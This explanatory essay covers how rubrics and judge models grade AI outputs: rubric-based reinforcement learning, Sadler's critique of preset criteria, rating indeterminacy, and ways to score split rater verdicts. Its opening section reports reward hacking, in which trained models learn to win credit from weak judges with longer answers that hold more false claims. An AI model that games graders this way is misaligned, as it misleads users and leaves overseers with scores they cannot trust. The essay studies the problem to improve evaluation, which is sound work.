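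Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better judge solves only part of the problem. They trained a smaller Qwen model with either a weak judge or a strong one, then had three leading models check the results. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science.

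Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the strong judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness dropped by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

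The rubrics help explain the contrast. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of criteria about what to include that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of criteria about faults and correctness fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer can be misleading or long-winded.

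This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. The verdicts without a rubric also came from models, but judge models tend to favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

Neither experiment suggests that vaguer criteria would be safer. Yang and colleagues suspect that generic criteria such as "well-organized" are the easiest to exploit, because a model can satisfy them on every question by opening with a tidy list. In their tests, however, criteria that asked for specific content, such as comparisons and limitations, were affected most. In the medical comparison, the rubrics' main fault was that they left things out.

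Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by hiding a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, though the score still fell 16–18 points from its peak. Hiding 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only on medical questions, was slightly worse than hiding none. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. With any method, developers need a test that the training process never uses, preferably one that includes overall judgments by people.

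### Sadler's case against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on university assessment, argued that no list of criteria fixed in advance can fully capture the quality of complex work. Teachers who add up scores for separate criteria sometimes find that the total doesn't match their view of the whole essay, for example when a brilliant essay is unremarkable on each criterion or a dull one does well on all of them.

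Sadler thought careless marking did not fully explain such mismatches. Any list includes only a few of the many possible criteria, and a teacher may discover only while reading an essay that an unlisted one matters for it. The listed criteria also overlap, and adding up how good each part is doesn't measure how well the parts work together. He preferred teachers to judge the whole work first and then explain the grade using whichever criteria had mattered. The professionals whose criteria drifted as they graded had the same difficulty.

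The main reply is that unstated standards are less fair. Students can't aim for a standard nobody has told them about, and they have little basis to appeal if they think a teacher misapplied it. Two teachers may also hold different standards without noticing, as the scattered grades in Diederich's 1961 study suggest.

Sadler answered that students can learn the standard by judging many examples themselves, and that teachers should give reasons for their grades. This is plausible for a class that works with one teacher for a term, but much less so for hundreds of raters who never meet, or for a benchmark whose results outsiders need to reproduce.

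His argument is a stronger objection to relying on the total alone than to having criteria. A rater can record an overall verdict before scoring the criteria, and the rubric's author can then read the answers where the verdict and the score conflict. The official score still comes from the criteria, so everyone knows how to earn it. If the conflicts are usually of the same kind, for instance because raters dislike long answers that score well, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

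### When detail is worth its cost

Detailed rubrics take time to write and can be hard to apply. Huynh and colleagues found that judge models tended to agree less with people when rubrics were more complex, although simpler instructions didn't reliably increase agreement. They counted a rubric as complex if raters had to weigh many criteria at once or resolve ambiguities themselves, or if its score levels depended on one another.

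Judge models' mistakes also suggest that the amount a rater must consider at once is what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three checkers refused. In about a third of these, the criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. A long rubric with one requirement per criterion may be easier to apply than a single dense paragraph.

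The American law professor Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between detail and discretion in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to settle it afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to decide in advance what is allowed, but a standard takes more work to use because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work this out in each case. Rules are therefore the better choice when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

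The same reasoning gives a rough test for rubrics. Let W be the extra time it takes to write a detailed criterion, n the number of times raters will use it, and s the time it saves per use. Let p be the reduction in the chance of an inconsistent verdict, and c the cost of one. Detail pays if

n(s + pc) > W

Suppose the extra detail takes six hours to write and saves raters half a minute per answer. The time saved equals the writing time after 720 answers. If the detail also reduces the rate of inconsistent verdicts by five percentage points, and each one takes 20 minutes to resolve, it saves another minute per answer on average, and the total saving equals the writing time after 240 answers. In a professional exam, where an inconsistent verdict can end someone's career, even a few candidates would justify a lot of detail.

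This test leaves out the harm done when the exact wording leads all the raters to the same wrong verdict. If the wording adds wrong verdicts on a share q of answers, and each one loses e minutes, the saving per answer shrinks to s + pc − qe. In the example, two extra wrong verdicts per hundred answers, each losing 75 minutes, would cancel the whole saving. No number of answers could then justify the exact wording, because the net saving on each would be zero.

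Whether exact wording is worth the effort depends on how often raters will apply a criterion, not on how many questions it covers. Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, but developers apply them again whenever they test another model, so the work of writing them is spread over many uses. A company that wants to review 30 unusual complaints once would do better with a general standard and two experienced people who write down their reasons.

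### Letting raters mark every defensible verdict

Some answers will remain indeterminate, meaning that more than one verdict is defensible under the rubric. Most evaluations still require raters to choose one, which hides whether they thought another was also reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and call the marked verdicts a response set. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the possible sets are pass alone, fail alone, and both.

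A simple formula connects the two formats. Let P be the share of raters who accept only a pass, F the share who accept only a fail, and B the share who accept both. Let t be the chance that someone who accepts both will choose a pass when forced to pick one. Then

share choosing a pass when forced = P + tB

share accepting a pass = P + B

For example, if P is 20%, F is 50%, B is 30% and t is one half, 35% of raters will choose a pass when forced, although 50% consider one reasonable. A group in which 35% accept only a pass and 65% accept only a fail would produce the same forced choices, so nobody can work out from the 35% which kind of group they have. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the options and instructions already tell raters what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable.

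The lost information matters when developers choose a judge model by how closely its ratings match people's. Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. The table shows invented figures for one comment, which each judge model has graded many times.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
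|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A assesses the comment exactly as people do, but when either label could fit, it chooses "toxic" while people choose "not toxic". Judge B always treats only one label as fitting. On forced choices, B matches people perfectly and A matches them poorly, so a developer would pick B. The website would then leave up a comment that 70% of people could reasonably call toxic.

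Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using nine commercial judge models and 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. They measured how well each judge made filtering decisions and how accurately it estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen for their match with people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. The judges also differed in how they resolved doubt. When a judge labelled a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge.

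The 31% is the largest gap they found, and it depends partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many raters would also have accepted another verdict, and they tried a range of values. They also modeled raters as resolving doubt in a uniform way. A test with response sets collected from people on all 11 tasks would be more convincing.

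Still, the proposed remedies are easy to try. A rubric can add a "both are reasonable" option, with exact instructions for when to use it. This option is separate from "cannot assess", which covers missing information. When there are more than two verdicts, raters can instead mark every verdict they find reasonable (a response set), although this takes more thought. A team that already has thousands of forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample to estimate how raters choose when in doubt. In the experiments, 100 such answers worked almost as well as complete response sets.

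### Four ways to score split verdicts

Evaluators who publish a benchmark usually want one score per system, and how they handle split verdicts can change which system ranks first. Suppose five raters grade 100 answers from each of two systems. System A has 50 unanimous passes, 20 unanimous fails and 30 answers that three of the five raters pass. System B has 64 unanimous passes, 21 unanimous fails and 15 answers that two of the five pass.

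| Treatment of split verdicts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 64% |
| An expert who passes a third of them | 60% | 69% |
| Vote shares | 68% | 70% |
| Removal of disputed answers | 71% | 75% |
| Lowest and highest defensible scores | 50–80% | 64–79% |

Majority vote puts A well ahead because it counts a three-to-two pass the same as a unanimous one. Majority vote works well when raters disagree because of random mistakes, since most raters will usually get an easy case right. When raters hold two reasonable views, it turns a narrow majority into a large difference in scores and leaves out the minority's view.

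Expert adjudication suits disagreements that extra knowledge can settle, such as whether a drug dose is safe. If the rubric leaves the verdict open, the expert only adds another opinion, and the score depends on how strict that expert is. Experts should therefore explain each ruling, and the rubric's author should add the ruling to the rubric if it would apply to other answers.

Vote shares score each answer by the fraction of raters who passed it, so a three-to-two pass counts as 0.6. This preserves more of the evidence than recording only pass or fail, and a similar method helps with judge models. A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score, but developers often use only the most likely one. If the model gives 40% to a score of 3, 35% to 4 and 25% to 5, the most likely score is 3 and the average is 3.85. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference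 with the Judgment Distribution* that using the average consistently worked better than using the most likely score.

A vote share for a single answer is very imprecise. If three of five raters pass it, the share of all similar raters who would pass it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Averages over many answers are much more precise. Unlike response sets, vote shares also can't distinguish a panel with two firm camps from one in which every rater finds both verdicts reasonable.

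Removing disputed items gives the cleanest agreement figures but changes what the benchmark tests. In the example, A loses 30 answers and B loses 15, so the two scores no longer cover the same questions. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators would have to remove a question for both systems if either answer split the raters, which would limit the comparison to questions that are easy to grade.

Removal makes more sense when the item is broken. Princeton HAL's benchmark page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the predecessor of the test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Princeton HAL also offers a version with only the 26 remaining tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since repaired many of its tasks, which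 keeps more of the original variety than removing them. In either case, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

Evaluators don't have to settle on one treatment if they publish every rater's verdict along with the score, because readers can then calculate the scores under the other treatments. Readers can also see that A's defensible scores run from 50% to 80% and B's from 64% to 79%, so the raters' clear verdicts alone don't establish which system is better.
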